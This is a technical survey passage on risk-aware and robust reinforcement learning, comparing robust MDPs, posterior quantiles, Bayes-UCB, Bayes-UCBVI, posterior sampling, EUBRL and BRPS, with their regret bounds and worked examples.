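Robust MDPs, which plan for the worst kernel in an ambiguity set, do without a posterior. The set usually surrounds a nominal kernel $P^\star$, that of the environment in which the agent trains. For a problem with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, the robust Bellman backup is

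$$Q_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + \min_{P\,:\,D(P,\,P^\star_h(\cdot \mid s,a)) \le \rho} P^{\top} V_{h+1},$$

where $h$ is the step, $D$ a measure of distance between distributions and $\rho$ the radius of the set. A common choice for $D$ is total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. The worst kernel in such a set moves a probability of $\rho$ from the best next states to the worst one.

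In the earlier example, an action leads to a state worth 10 or to one worth 0, each with nominal probability one half. With $\rho = 0.1$, the action's robust next-state value is 4, about the same as the posterior 0.1-quantile after 40 visits split evenly between the two states. More data raise the quantile but leave the robust value at 4. If a known alternative is worth 4.5, the robust agent never takes the uncertain action.

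Wang and Zhou object that planning for a single worst case is inflexible, especially when that case is unlikely. In the two small examples, for instance, a worst-case planner whose ambiguity set contains both kernels stays safe even if the bad kernel has a probability of one in a million. An agent at $\alpha = 0.1$ takes the risk as soon as that probability falls below 10%.

Worst-case planning needs no prior, and its guarantee holds for every kernel in the set. It also suits uncertainty that training data cannot reduce. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the aim of distributionally robust reinforcement learning as performing well even when the deployment environment differs from the training environment. A robot that trains in one town learns nothing about how the next town differs, but its posterior still narrows, so planning with a quantile of that posterior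 becomes less and less cautious. The designer of a robust MDP has to choose the set's radius instead, and the guarantee does not apply if the next town lies outside the set.

Some methods soften the worst case. One approach replaces the hard limit of the set with a penalty that increases with a kernel's distance from the nominal one. Derman, Mankowitz and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning*, keep a set of fixed radius but centre it on the posterior mean, so that it moves as data come in. They then estimate how uncertain the resulting robust values are. Their uncertainty robust Bellman equation (URBE) is

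$$w_h(s,a) = \nu_h(s,a) + \gamma^2 \sum_{s',a'} \pi_h(a' \mid s')\, \mathbb{E}[\hat p_h(s' \mid s,a)]\, w_{h+1}(s',a'),$$

where $\hat p$ is the worst kernel in the current set and $\nu$ measures the posterior uncertainty about its probabilities. The solution $w$ is an upper bound on the posterior variance of the robust value, and the agent uses it as a bonus for exploration. In their experiments with neural networks, an agent of this kind was less conservative than earlier robust methods and adapted much faster when the dynamics changed.

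### Learning a robust policy online

In most of the work on online robust learning, the agent collects data only from the nominal environment, while its score is the worst-case value over the set. The robust regret over $K$ episodes is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[ V^{\star,\mathrm{rob}}(s_1) - V^{\pi_k,\mathrm{rob}}(s_1) \big],$$

where $V^{\mathrm{rob}}$ is the worst-case value and $\pi_k$ the policy in episode $k$. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Online Policy Optimization for Robust MDP*, give a practical reason for this arrangement. A company may get feedback only from its own system, while its clients bear the risk of deployment and will not share details for reasons of privacy.

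Their algorithm adds a bonus of order $1/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$ to the robust backup, so the agent favours actions it has seldom tried. They presented the first regret bound for this problem, which grows like $\sqrt{K}$. But Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, found an essential flaw in the proof and consider the bound invalid. Song and colleagues still cite the bound when comparing their own result with earlier ones.

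Lu and colleagues also prove that the problem is impossible in general with total-variation sets. In their example, an agent starts in a good state and never leaves it during training. The worst kernel in the set sends it to a bad state with probability $\rho$, where it has to know which of two actions is more likely to lead back. Training in the nominal environment never provides this information, so robust regret grows in proportion to $K$ for any algorithm. A bonus cannot help because no action available in training would reveal the answer, whereas the trapped agent of the second example could have learned the truth by taking another action.

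Learning becomes possible if the lowest robust value of any state is zero, for example because there is a failure state in which the agent earns nothing more. The worst kernel then moves probability to a state whose value the agent already knows, and the algorithm of Lu and colleagues has robust regret of order $\sqrt{K}$. More robustness can reduce the data the algorithm needs, because the chance of failure at every step makes distant rewards matter less. With 40 steps per episode, their bound on the number of samples is about four times smaller at $\rho = 0.1$ than at $\rho = 0$.

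Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, avoid the condition by measuring distance with the chi-squared and Kullback–Leibler divergences. These depend on the ratio of new to old probabilities, so the sets cannot include transitions that never occur in training. For chi-squared sets of radius $\sigma$, they prove a robust regret bound of order $\sqrt{H^4(1+\sigma)SAK}$, where $H$ is the number of steps per episode and $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. This matches their lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The bound for Kullback–Leibler sets is much weaker because it contains a factor of $e^{H^2}$, about 70 billion for episodes of five steps, which does not appear in the lower bound. In tests on FrozenLake and a gambling problem, their algorithms had lower robust regret than a standard optimistic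 algorithm that ignores robustness.

Research in 2026 has moved on to several agents and large state spaces. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) defines a coefficient that measures how well data from the nominal environment limit errors in value predictions under the worst case. This coefficient appears in the regret bound and represents the difficulty that Lu and colleagues identified.

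### Whether bonuses undo early caution

Song and colleagues object that the bonuses in these algorithms are largest early in learning, when the agent has little data, and can influence its choices at that stage more than the robust values do. When this happens, the policy the agent follows while learning is not robust, even if its final policy is. They raise the same objection to Wang and Zhou's 2025 algorithm, whose regret analysis also relies on an extra bonus.

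The formulas support the objection. One term of the bonus in the algorithm of Lu and colleagues is proportional to $H^2S/N$, where $N$ is the number of visits to a state-action pair at a given step of the episode. With 16 states, 40 steps and a constant of 1, this term exceeds 40, the highest total reward possible in an episode, until $N$ reaches 640. Because the algorithm caps its estimates at the highest possible value, the pair's score equals the cap until then, whatever its robust value. A logarithmic factor in the full formula prolongs this phase.

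One possible defense of these algorithms is that their agents explore in a training environment, often a simulator, where a bad episode harms nobody. On this view, robustness matters for the deployed policy, and caution during training would only delay that policy. Another possible defense is that an agent with no incentive to explore may fall into the self-confirming trap, which worst-case planning makes more likely.

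A third possible answer is that robust regret already counts early mistakes. According to *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026), the online setting counts performance throughout exploration as well as the final policy's performance. This answer is weaker, because the proven bounds allow the agent to perform badly for a very long time at the start. With 16 states, four actions, 40 steps and $\sigma = 1$, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the chi-squared bound of Ghosh and colleagues falls below the largest possible regret only after about 205,000 episodes. Until then, the bound would hold even if the agent earned no reward.

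The first answer is convincing for an agent that trains in a simulator, but Song and colleagues consider agents that learn during deployment, for instance in a public health programme, where early mistakes can harm patients. These agents also have a different goal, which is to find the best policy for the environment they are in. A robust learner with a fixed set may keep avoiding the best action there. A designer could make the bonuses smaller so that the robust values affect the agent's choices from the start, but the regret proofs need bonuses large enough to cover the estimation error.

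## How a high quantile drives exploration

At a high posterior quantile, an action the agent knows little about scores well above its mean value, so the agent tries it without needing a separate exploration bonus. This is a form of optimism in the face of uncertainty, a principle behind many learning algorithms. The agent loses nothing if the action is as good as its score, and if the action is worse, seeing the results lowers its score and the agent soon switches to another.

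### A well-known option and a little-known one

Suppose a bandit has two arms, each of which gives a reward of 1 with unknown probability and 0 otherwise. The first arm has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 tries and the second in 5 of 10. With uniform priors, the posteriors for the two success rates are Beta(601, 401) and Beta(6, 6).

| Level α | First arm (600 of 1,000) | Second arm (5 of 10) |
|---|---|---|
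| 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

At the median or any lower quantile, the agent stays with the first arm. At quantiles above about 0.78, it tries the second arm, even though its best estimate for that arm is lower, because there is still a 25% posterior probability that the second arm's success rate is above 0.6.

The agent loses few successes by finding out whether the second arm is better. Suppose the first arm's true rate is 0.6 and the second's is 0.5. At $\alpha = 0.95$, the second arm's score typically falls below the first's after about 30 more tries, which yield about 3 fewer successes on average than the first arm would have. If the second arm's rate is 0.7 instead, the agent can gain about 100 successes in every 1,000 steps from then on. An agent that uses the median misses this gain because it never goes back to the second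 arm.

### Why the level has to rise

A fixed high level can still fail. Suppose the agent knows that one arm is worth 0.6, and a new arm is really worth 0.7. If the new arm's first three tries all fail, which has a probability of 2.7%, its 0.95-quantile drops to 0.53. The agent then abandons it and loses 0.1 per step forever. The same thing happened to the delivery robot at $\alpha = 0.9$ after two failed tours.

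Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2012), in *On Bayesian Upper Confidence Bounds for Bandit Problems*, avoid this by raising the level over time. Their algorithm, Bayes-UCB, takes the arm with the highest posterior quantile at level

$$\alpha_t = 1 - \frac{1}{t\,(\ln n)^c},$$

where $t$ is the current step, $n$ the total number of steps and $c$ a constant. In an earlier workshop paper, *On the efficiency of Bayesian bandit algorithms*, they note that others had already used posterior quantiles, but at fixed levels and without an analysis of regret.

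With the simpler level $1 - 1/t$, the new arm's score after three failures is $1 - t^{-1/4}$. This exceeds 0.6 from step 40 on, so the agent tries the arm again. After ten straight failures, the agent would wait until about step 24,000. While the agent ignores an arm, the arm's posterior stays the same, but its score rises with the level until the agent tries it again.

The rate $1/t$ is justified because it limits how often the agent underrates an arm. At each step, the posterior probability that an arm is better than its score is one minus the level. Over a million steps, the agent therefore expects to underrate a given arm 50,000 times at a fixed level of 0.95. At level $1 - 1/t$, the expected number is the sum of $1/t$ over those steps, or about 14.

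### From a quantile to a bonus

The level $1 - 1/t$ also reproduces the bonus of a standard non-Bayesian method, the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm. After $n_a$ tries of arm $a$, the posterior for its success rate is roughly normal, with a mean near the observed rate $\hat\mu_a$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n_a}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single reward. A standard normal variable exceeds $z$ with probability at most $e^{-z^2/2}$. Setting this bound equal to $1/t$ gives $z = \sqrt{2\ln t}$, so the quantile is at most about

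$$\hat\mu_a + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_a}}.$$

For rewards of 0 or 1, $\sigma$ is at most one half. Setting $\sigma = 1/2$ gives the bonus used in one common version of UCB, $\sqrt{\ln t/(2n_a)}$. The version in the survey by Ghavamzadeh and colleagues uses a bonus twice as large, $\sqrt{2\ln t/n_a}$.

The quantile uses the variance estimated from the data, so it is often less optimistic than either version of UCB. At step 1,000, an arm with 50 successes in 100 tries has a quantile of 0.65, while the UCB version with the smaller bonus gives 0.69. For an arm with 10 successes in 100 tries, the figures are 0.22 and 0.29. The difference matters most when success rates are close to 0 or 1, where UCB explores much more than it needs to.

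An agent with such a bonus stops trying an inferior arm once the bonus is smaller than the gap $\Delta$ between that arm and the best one. This happens after about $2\sigma^2\ln t/\Delta^2$ tries. For arms worth 0.5 and 0.6 this is $50\ln t$, or about 690 tries in a million steps. Lai and Robbins proved that any algorithm that does well in every such bandit must, in the long run, try the inferior arm at least $\ln t$ divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two arms' reward distributions. Here that is $49\ln t$ tries, so no such algorithm can do much better.

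Kaufmann and colleagues prove that Bayes-UCB with $c \ge 5$ attains this bound asymptotically for rewards of 0 or 1. The result holds for every fixed pair of success rates, so it does not require a correct prior. *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation* (2016) extends it to a broad family of reward distributions, including Poisson and normal ones, and to any prior with a positive density over all possible means. That proof uses a slightly modified score and requires $c \ge 7$. *Finite-Time Logarithmic Bayes Regret Upper Bounds* (2023) bounds Bayes-UCB's regret averaged over the prior.

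In simulations with two arms and 500 steps, which Kaufmann and colleagues repeated 5,000 times, Bayes-UCB had lower regret than KL-UCB, a non-Bayesian algorithm with the same asymptotic guarantee. Regret was lower still for a third method, which scores each arm by the highest price worth paying to play it during the remaining steps. This scoring makes the method explore less as the end approaches, whereas the quantile level in Bayes-UCB keeps rising until the last step, when information is no longer useful.

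### Quantiles in optimistic planning

In an MDP, an action can be worth trying because of where it leads several steps later, so optimism has to pass back through the Bellman equation. Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues (2022), in *From Dirichlet to Rubin*, extend Bayes-UCB to this case. Their algorithm, Bayes-UCBVI, learns over $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each, with known rewards between 0 and 1. Before each episode, the agent works backwards from the last step:

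$$\bar Q_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + \rho^{\kappa}_{\phi_h(s,a)}\big(P^{\top}\bar V_{h+1}\big), \qquad \bar V_h(s) = \max_a \bar Q_h(s,a).$$

This is the quantile backup of the BR-MDP without discounting, with a separate posterior and level $\kappa$ for each step, state and action. If the agent has already tried the action $n$ times in that state and at that step, the level is

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{C\,\delta}{SAH\,(2n+1)^3\,(n+n_0)^{3/2}},$$

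where $C$ is a small constant, $\delta$ the allowed probability that the regret bound fails, and $n_0$ the weight of the prior. Unlike in Bayes-UCB, the level rises with the number of visits and not with the clock.

The prior is also optimistic. Tiapkin and colleagues add a fictional state that the agent can never leave and that gives a reward of 2 per step, more than any real state. The prior consists of $n_0$ imaginary transitions to this state, so an untried action has the highest possible score at every quantile level. A uniform Dirichlet prior would be only weakly optimistic when there are many possible next states.

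The proof needs the quantile to be high enough, but not too high. To show the first, the researchers derive a new lower bound on the upper tail of a Dirichlet-weighted sum. For the second, they show that the quantile exceeds the mean by at most

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\bar P}[\bar V_{h+1}]\,\ell}{n+n_0}} + \frac{4\sqrt2\,H\,\ell}{n+n_0}, \qquad \ell = \ln\frac{1}{1-\kappa},$$

where $\bar P$ is the posterior mean kernel. The first term depends on the variance of the next state's value, unlike the finite-sample bound of Song and colleagues, which uses only the range. Earlier algorithms needed a carefully designed bonus to get this dependence.

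With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret in any fixed environment is of order $\sqrt{H^3SAT} + H^3S^2A$, up to logarithmic factors. The first term matches the lower bound for any algorithm, but it dominates only when $T$ exceeds $H^3S^3A$. In the paper's grid world, that is about 230 billion episodes. The proof also needs a heavy prior, with $n_0$ above 110 for 1,000 episodes, so after 100 visits to a state-action pair the agent still expects to reach the fictional state more than half the time.

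That grid world has five connected rooms, with a small reward in the leftmost room and a large one in the rightmost. The agent starts in the middle and has 30 steps per episode. Over four runs, Bayes-UCBVI had much lower average regret than UCBVI, which uses explicit bonuses. A variant that approximates the quantile by randomly reweighting past outcomes did about as well as posterior sampling.

Tiapkin and colleagues also combined the method with a neural network and tested it on 57 Atari games. This version performed about as well as a similar network that explores by picking one of its value estimates at random. Both did better than a standard method without such exploration.

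### Posterior sampling

Posterior sampling explores without a fixed quantile level. In a bandit, the agent draws one success rate from each arm's posterior and takes the arm with the highest draw. In the example where one arm has 600 successes in 1,000 tries and the other has 5 in 10, the agent tries the little-known arm about a quarter of the time, because that is the posterior probability that this arm is better. Drawing from a posterior is the same as taking its quantile at a level chosen uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Each arm gets a new random level at every step, so early bad luck does not rule out an arm permanently.

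For MDPs, the corresponding algorithm is PSRL, which *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013) presents as an alternative to optimism. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one transition kernel and follows the best policy for it until the episode ends. Keeping the same kernel lets the agent carry out a whole plan for reaching a promising distant state.

Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, split the regret of an episode into two parts:

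$$\big(V^* - V^{\pi_k}_{M_k}\big) + \big(V^{\pi_k}_{M_k} - V^{\pi_k}\big),$$

where $M_k$ is the environment that the agent plans for in episode $k$ and $\pi_k$ the best policy for it. Optimistic algorithms choose $M_k$ so that the first part is almost never positive. With posterior sampling, the first part is zero on average, because given the data, the sampled environment and the true one have the same distribution. The second part is the estimation error for the policy the agent follows, and it shrinks as that policy produces data. Hence, if a standard analysis bounds the regret of an optimistic algorithm by $f$, the Bayesian regret of PSRL is at most $2f + 2$.

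Osband and Van Roy argue that existing optimistic algorithms are far too optimistic because they give every state and action its own confidence set and then assume the best in all of them at once. In one test, a single action leads to a state with a reward of 0 or 1. After 1,000 episodes, the value estimates from UCRL2, an optimistic algorithm, were far too high when there were many possible states, while those from PSRL stayed accurate. Osband and Van Roy also argue that an optimistic algorithm without this flaw would probably take too long to compute.

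Nested quantiles overstate values in the same way. On the robot's 16-district route, the nested value at level 0.9 is more than five posterior standard deviations above the mean, and a draw from the posterior would almost never be that high.

The theorem does not establish that sampling is better, because it compares guarantees, and the optimistic algorithm's actual regret may be much lower than $f$. It also holds only on average over a correct prior. For the worst environment, Tiapkin and colleagues give the best proven bound for PSRL as order $H^2S\sqrt{AT}$. This is larger than the leading term for Bayes-UCBVI by a factor of $\sqrt{HS}$, or 62 in their grid world, although they believe their technique could close the gap. Bayes-UCBVI shows that, despite the nesting, an optimistic algorithm can be practical to compute and still have the best possible rate for large $T$.

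Some algorithms combine the two ideas. Agrawal and Jia (2017), in *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning*, draw several kernels for each state and action from a widened posterior and let the planner use whichever draw is best. The number of draws then acts much like a quantile level: with ten draws from a given distribution, the median of the highest is at the 0.93-quantile. (Taking the worst of several draws would make the agent cautious instead.)

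Agrawal and Jia state a regret bound of order $D\sqrt{SAT}$ for large $T$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $D$ is the longest expected time to get from one state to another by the fastest route. However, Tiapkin and colleagues credit Agrawal and Jia only with a bound proportional to $S$, so the improvement to $\sqrt S$ is doubtful. *Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Few Samples and Tight Guarantees* (2022) later follows up on the approach.

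### Recent work on directed exploration

Among newer methods, *Q-learning with Posterior Sampling* (2025) applies sampling to Q-learning, and EUBRL, the algorithm of Ma and Lee, replaces the usual bonus. An ordinary bonus is added to the estimated reward even when that estimate is unreliable, and a small error in the reward can distort the values of many states. EUBRL takes a weighted average instead:

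$$\tilde r(s,a) = (1-u)\,\hat r(s,a) + u\,\mathcal{E}(s,a), \qquad u = \frac{\mathcal{E}(s,a)}{\mathcal{E}_{\max}},$$

where $\hat r$ is the estimated reward and $\mathcal{E}$ a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Suppose that $\mathcal{E} = 1/\sqrt n$ after $n$ visits and that its maximum is 1. After one visit, the agent ignores the reward estimate completely and values the action for its uncertainty alone. After four visits the estimate has a weight of one half, and after 100 visits a weight of 0.9. The agent then plans with the posterior mean kernel.

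For discounted MDPs, Ma and Lee prove a regret bound of order $\sqrt{SAT}/(1-\gamma)^{1.5}$ for large $T$, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. They also bound the number of steps on which the agent's policy is worse than the best one by more than a given amount. They say their algorithm is the first in this setting to come close to the best possible bound on this number without a simulator that can produce a transition from any state on request.

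EUBRL was tested on four kinds of task. The table gives the total reward over 1,000 steps in two small tasks, averaged over 500 runs for EUBRL.

| Algorithm | Chain | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| EUBRL | 3,473 | 395 |
| Additive bonus (BEB) | 3,430 | 386 |
| PSRL | 3,158 | 377 |
| Posterior mean, no bonus | 3,078 | 233 |

EUBRL's lead over the best older methods is small on Chain and Loop. Two of them scored 3,465 and 3,462 on Chain, within EUBRL's standard error of 16, and a third scored 394 on Loop. The differences were larger in DeepSea, where the agent must make a long series of correct moves, each with a small penalty, to reach the only large reward. PSRL performed poorly as the grid grew, which Ma and Lee attribute to sampling too often. With a more exploratory prior, EUBRL solved the random version of DeepSea in all 20 runs at every size.

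The fourth task, LazyChain, contains a temptation much like the robot's local work. The agent starts in the middle of a chain and can stay there without penalty or move at a penalty of 1 per move. The reward at the left end barely offsets the penalty for getting there, while the right end gives a net gain. EUBRL found the right end more reliably and in fewer steps than the other methods.

EUBRL can fail when its prior is confident but wrong. Ma and Lee construct a two-armed bandit in which the prior assigns the better arm a low value with little uncertainty, and the agent is then very likely to keep choosing the worse arm forever. A fixed quantile level has the same weakness. Bayes-UCB raises its quantile level over time, which eventually corrects such a prior as long as the prior does not rule out the true value, but this can take a very long time.

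### What optimism costs

An optimistic agent first explores where its estimates are worst. This is efficient for learning, but Song and colleagues object that methods such as Bayes-UCBVI and EUBRL do not explicitly control the risk of acting on such estimates.

The argument that the agent soon discovers a bad action also assumes that it can recover. In the earlier example, the risky, irreversible action is worth 9 under the good kernel and −9 under the bad one, while the safe action is worth 3. If the good kernel has a posterior probability of only 15%, the risky action is worth −6.3 on average, but its score at $\alpha = 0.9$ is 9, so the agent takes it. The agent learns at once which kernel is true, but by then it is probably stuck in the bad state permanently.

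Standard regret bounds give little protection against such mistakes because they apply to settings where the agent can recover. In episodic problems, the agent starts again after $H$ steps. Agrawal and Jia assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, and they point out that no interesting bound is possible in their setting without some such condition.

In the discounted setting, per-step regret is measured from the agent's current state, so it is zero once the agent is stuck. The mistake adds 12 to the total regret only once, and the average regret per step still goes to zero. An algorithm can therefore have a regret bound of order $\sqrt T$ even if its first step leaves the agent permanently stuck.

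Bayes-UCB has no cautious period, even though its quantile level rises over time. With $n = 500$ and $c = 5$, the level is 0.9999 at the first step. Even the simpler schedule $1 - 1/t$ reaches the median at the second step and 0.9 at the tenth. The level rises only so that the agent returns to arms it has neglected, and a bandit has no irreversible mistakes to be cautious about.

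## Estimating the quantile from samples or an ensemble

The posterior quantiles are easy to compute when there are two possible next states, as in most of the examples so far. With three or more next states of different value, the expected next-state value is a weighted sum of the components of a Dirichlet vector, and its quantiles generally have no formula. The agent has to estimate them, usually from random draws of the transition probabilities. Song and colleagues use hundreds of draws per action to keep the sampling error small. Wang and Zhou's 2025 algorithm uses only a few, because the sampling error makes the agent explore.

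### Drawing, backing up and sorting

For one action in one state, the agent draws $M$ probability vectors $P^1,\dots,P^M$ from its posterior and computes the backup under each:

$$Z_j = \sum_{s'} P^j(s')\,\big[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\,\big].$$

Here, the reward may depend on the next state. The agent sorts the results from lowest to highest and takes the one at rank $\lceil M\alpha \rceil$, which is $M\alpha$ rounded up. With $M = 439$ draws and $\alpha = 0.1$, this is the 44th lowest result.

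Song and colleagues draw the vectors once per round of planning and reuse them in every pass of value iteration. The value at a given rank in a fixed list is itself a quantile, so it has the monotonicity and translation properties used to prove that value iteration converges to a single answer. With new draws in every pass, the values would keep fluctuating and might never meet the stopping rule, which in these experiments is a change of at most $10^{-8}$.

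The estimate has a standard error of about $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)/M}\,/\,g$, where $g$ is the probability density of the backup at the quantile. Densities are low in the tails, so extreme levels need more draws. Because $g$ depends on the posterior and on the current values, the researchers replace it with the standard normal density $\varphi$ and set

$$M = \min\Big\{2048,\ \Big\lceil c\,\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{\varphi(z_\alpha)^2} \Big\rceil\Big\},$$

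where $c$ is a constant between 150 and 250, depending on the experiment. With $c = 150$, the rule gives the following numbers.

| Level α | Draws per state-action pair |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 236 |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 261 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 439 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 670 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 2,048 (the cap) |

For a normal posterior, the rule keeps the standard error at $1/\sqrt{c}$ posterior standard deviations at every level below the cap, or about 0.08 for $c = 150$. In the example with next-state values of 0 and 10 and a Beta(3, 3) posterior, the 0.1-quantile is 2.47, and an estimate from 439 draws has a standard error of about 0.14.

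The cap makes the estimate less accurate at very high levels. At 0.999 the rule would require about 13,200 draws, and with the cap of 2,048 the standard error is 0.21 posterior standard deviations. Above about 0.9995 the agent uses its highest draw, whatever the level. A planner using a level of 0.9999, as Bayes-UCB can from its first step, would need a much higher cap or a different estimator.

The draws also take a lot of computation. For the 64 state-action pairs of FrozenLake, with $c = 250$ and $\alpha = 0.1$ everywhere, one round of planning needs about 47,000 probability vectors, compared with 64 for posterior sampling. Song and colleagues treat this computation as a negligible burden compared with acting in the real environment, and they leave the sampling error out of their regret analysis.

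They leave open how an agent could reuse earlier draws. The posterior for a state-action pair changes only when the agent visits that pair, so the agent can reuse its draws until then. After a transition to $s'$, it could still keep the old draws and weight each one by its value of $p(s')$, following Bayes' rule. After many new observations, a few draws would carry most of the weight, and the agent would have to draw again.

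To estimate the whole-policy 0.1-quantile of a given policy, Song and colleagues use 147 complete kernels and take the 15th lowest value.

### Sampling bias in Q-learning

Q-learning uses a new random backup each time it corrects its estimates. For a mean, one draw per backup is enough because the errors average out to zero. But quantile estimates from a small, fixed number of draws are biased, and averaging does not remove the bias. In the Beta(3, 3) example, the lowest of ten draws averages 2.2, while the true 0.1-quantile is 2.5. An agent that used this estimate in every backup would settle at about 2.2, however long it trained.

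Wang and Zhou (2023) deal with this by changing the number of draws for each state-action pair. At each stage, the agent adds one draw if it has received no new data about the pair. Otherwise it removes one, down to a set minimum. If data about a pair stop arriving, the number of draws keeps growing and the bias disappears. If data keep arriving, the posterior narrows until even a few draws are close to the true value. They prove that the bias vanishes in both cases and use this result to prove that Q-learning converges.

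### Optimization for convex risk measures

Value iteration becomes impractical if the posterior is part of the state, as in the formulation of Lin and colleagues, because there are infinitely many possible posteriors. Lin and Zhou (2023), in *Approximate Bilevel Difference Convex Programming for Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes*, turn the problem into an optimization over value functions. Their agent minimizes costs, and they look for the largest function $V$ that satisfies

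$$V(s,\mu) \le \rho_\mu\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[\,C(s,a,\xi) + \gamma V(s',\mu')\,]\big)$$

for every state $s$, posterior $\mu$ and action $a$, where $C$ is the cost of one step. Any function that satisfies these inequalities is at or below the optimal cost, and the largest one is equal to it.

If $\rho$ is the mean, this is a linear program. If $\rho$ is CVaR, the right-hand side is a convex function of $V$, and each constraint contains a difference of two convex functions. A standard way to solve such problems is to replace the right-hand side with its tangent at the current solution, solve the resulting convex problem and repeat.

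Lin and Zhou make the computation finite by keeping only some of the possible posteriors, which gives a lower bound on the optimal cost. The cost of the resulting policy gives an upper bound, and adding more posteriors narrows the gap. The earlier approximation by Lin and colleagues gave only an upper bound, with no guarantee of how close it was to the optimal cost.

The method does not cover the quantile, although the quantile appears in the formula for CVaR. For a cost $X$, the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases is

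$$\min_x \Big\{ x + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(X-x)^+\big] \Big\},$$

where $(X-x)^+$ is the amount by which $X$ exceeds $x$, or zero if it does not. The minimum is the CVaR, and the $x$ that attains it is the quantile where the bad tail begins. The minimum is convex in $X$, but the minimizing $x$ in general is not.

### Using few draws on purpose

Bayesian Risk-Averse Posterior Sampling (BRPS), Wang and Zhou's 2025 algorithm, uses CVaR. The exact CVaR gives no incentive to explore, so a BRPS agent draws only a small number $n$ of environments from its posterior at the start of each episode. It estimates the CVaR of every backup from those environments, finds the best policy by value iteration, and follows it for a fixed number of steps before updating the posterior.

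In the regret analysis and the FrozenLake experiments, the risk level determines the number of draws. With the level converted to the scale used here, the rule is $n = \lceil 1/\alpha \rceil$, and the CVaR estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n\alpha}\,Z_{(1)} + \Big(1-\frac{1}{n\alpha}\Big)\,Z_{(2)},$$

where $Z_{(1)}$ and $Z_{(2)}$ are the lowest and second-lowest backups. If $1/\alpha$ is a whole number, only the lowest counts, so the agent uses the lower of two draws at $\alpha = 0.5$ and the lowest of ten at 0.1. For the proofs, Wang and Zhou use the second-lowest draw if $1/\alpha$ is not a whole number. At $\alpha = 1$, where CVaR is the mean, there is one draw and the algorithm becomes Thompson sampling.

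The $k$-th lowest of $n$ draws from a continuous posterior is the posterior quantile at a random level with distribution Beta$(k, n+1-k)$. The table applies this to the delivery robot after two successes in four tours. Touring is better than local work if $p$ is above 0.6, and the posterior probability of this is 32%. If the robot uses its lowest draw, it tours only when all $n$ draws are above 0.6.

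| Draws | Draw used | Average level | Middle 90% of levels | Chance of touring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the only one | 0.50 | 0.05–0.95 | 32% |
| 2 | lowest | 0.33 | 0.03–0.78 | 10% |
| 5 | lowest | 0.17 | 0.01–0.45 | 0.3% |
| 10 | lowest | 0.09 | 0.005–0.26 | 1 in 96,000 |
| 439 | 44th lowest | 0.10 | 0.08–0.12 | practically zero |

More draws would reduce exploration even if the level stayed the same. At $\alpha = 0.5$, a robot with two draws tours 10% of the time. With 20 draws, its estimate of the value of touring would be the average of the worst ten, which would usually fall between about 2.0 and 2.6 and almost never reach 4, the value of local work.

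Sampling noise can get an agent out of a self-confirming trap. In the earlier example, where the good kernel has a posterior probability of 80%, a BRPS agent at $\alpha = 0.1$ explores whenever all ten of its draws are the good kernel. The probability of this is $0.8^{10}$, or 11%, so the agent takes about nine episodes on average to first explore.

But the noise also weakens the protection against irreversible mistakes. In the example where the risky action can lead to a permanent bad state, the BRPS agent takes that action with probability 11% in each episode, so it has a 68% chance of taking it at least once in ten episodes. With 439 draws, an agent using the estimated 0.1-quantile would take it less than once in a million rounds of planning.

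### What is proved about BRPS

Wang and Zhou prove their main results for contextual bandits, in which the agent sees a description of the situation, called the context, before it chooses an arm. The expected reward is a linear function of the context, with unknown coefficients for each arm.

The first bound is on Bayesian risk regret, which compares the chosen arm with the arm that has the highest exact CVaR under the current posterior. For $\alpha \le 0.5$, and with a truncated normal distribution in place of the true posterior, this regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}\ln T$. The bound also scales as $1/\alpha$, so it is larger for more cautious agents, which use a smaller $\alpha$.

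The proof uses the fact that the lowest of $n$ draws is, on average, at least as high as the CVaR at level $1/n$. In the Beta(3, 3) example with ten draws, the lowest draw averages 2.2 and the CVaR is 1.8. The agent's estimates are therefore slightly optimistic relative to the CVaR, its cautious standard. Because the agent chooses the arm with the highest estimate, its regret is at most the amount by which it overrates that arm, and this amount shrinks as the agent collects data from the arm.

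The bound on Bayesian risk regret shows only that BRPS stays close to the cautious choice, not that it finds the best arm. An agent that always maximizes the exact CVaR has zero Bayesian risk regret, even if it is caught in a self-confirming trap and its ordinary regret grows at every step.

Wang and Zhou also bound the ordinary regret for a version that draws from a widened posterior. The bound grows like $\sqrt{T \ln^3 T}$, but it contains the factor $(4\sqrt{\pi}\,e)^{1+1/\alpha}$, which is about 7,200 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and about $10^{14}$ at $\alpha = 0.1$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the bound stays above the largest possible regret for more than $10^{28}$ steps, so it provides no practical guarantee for a cautious agent.

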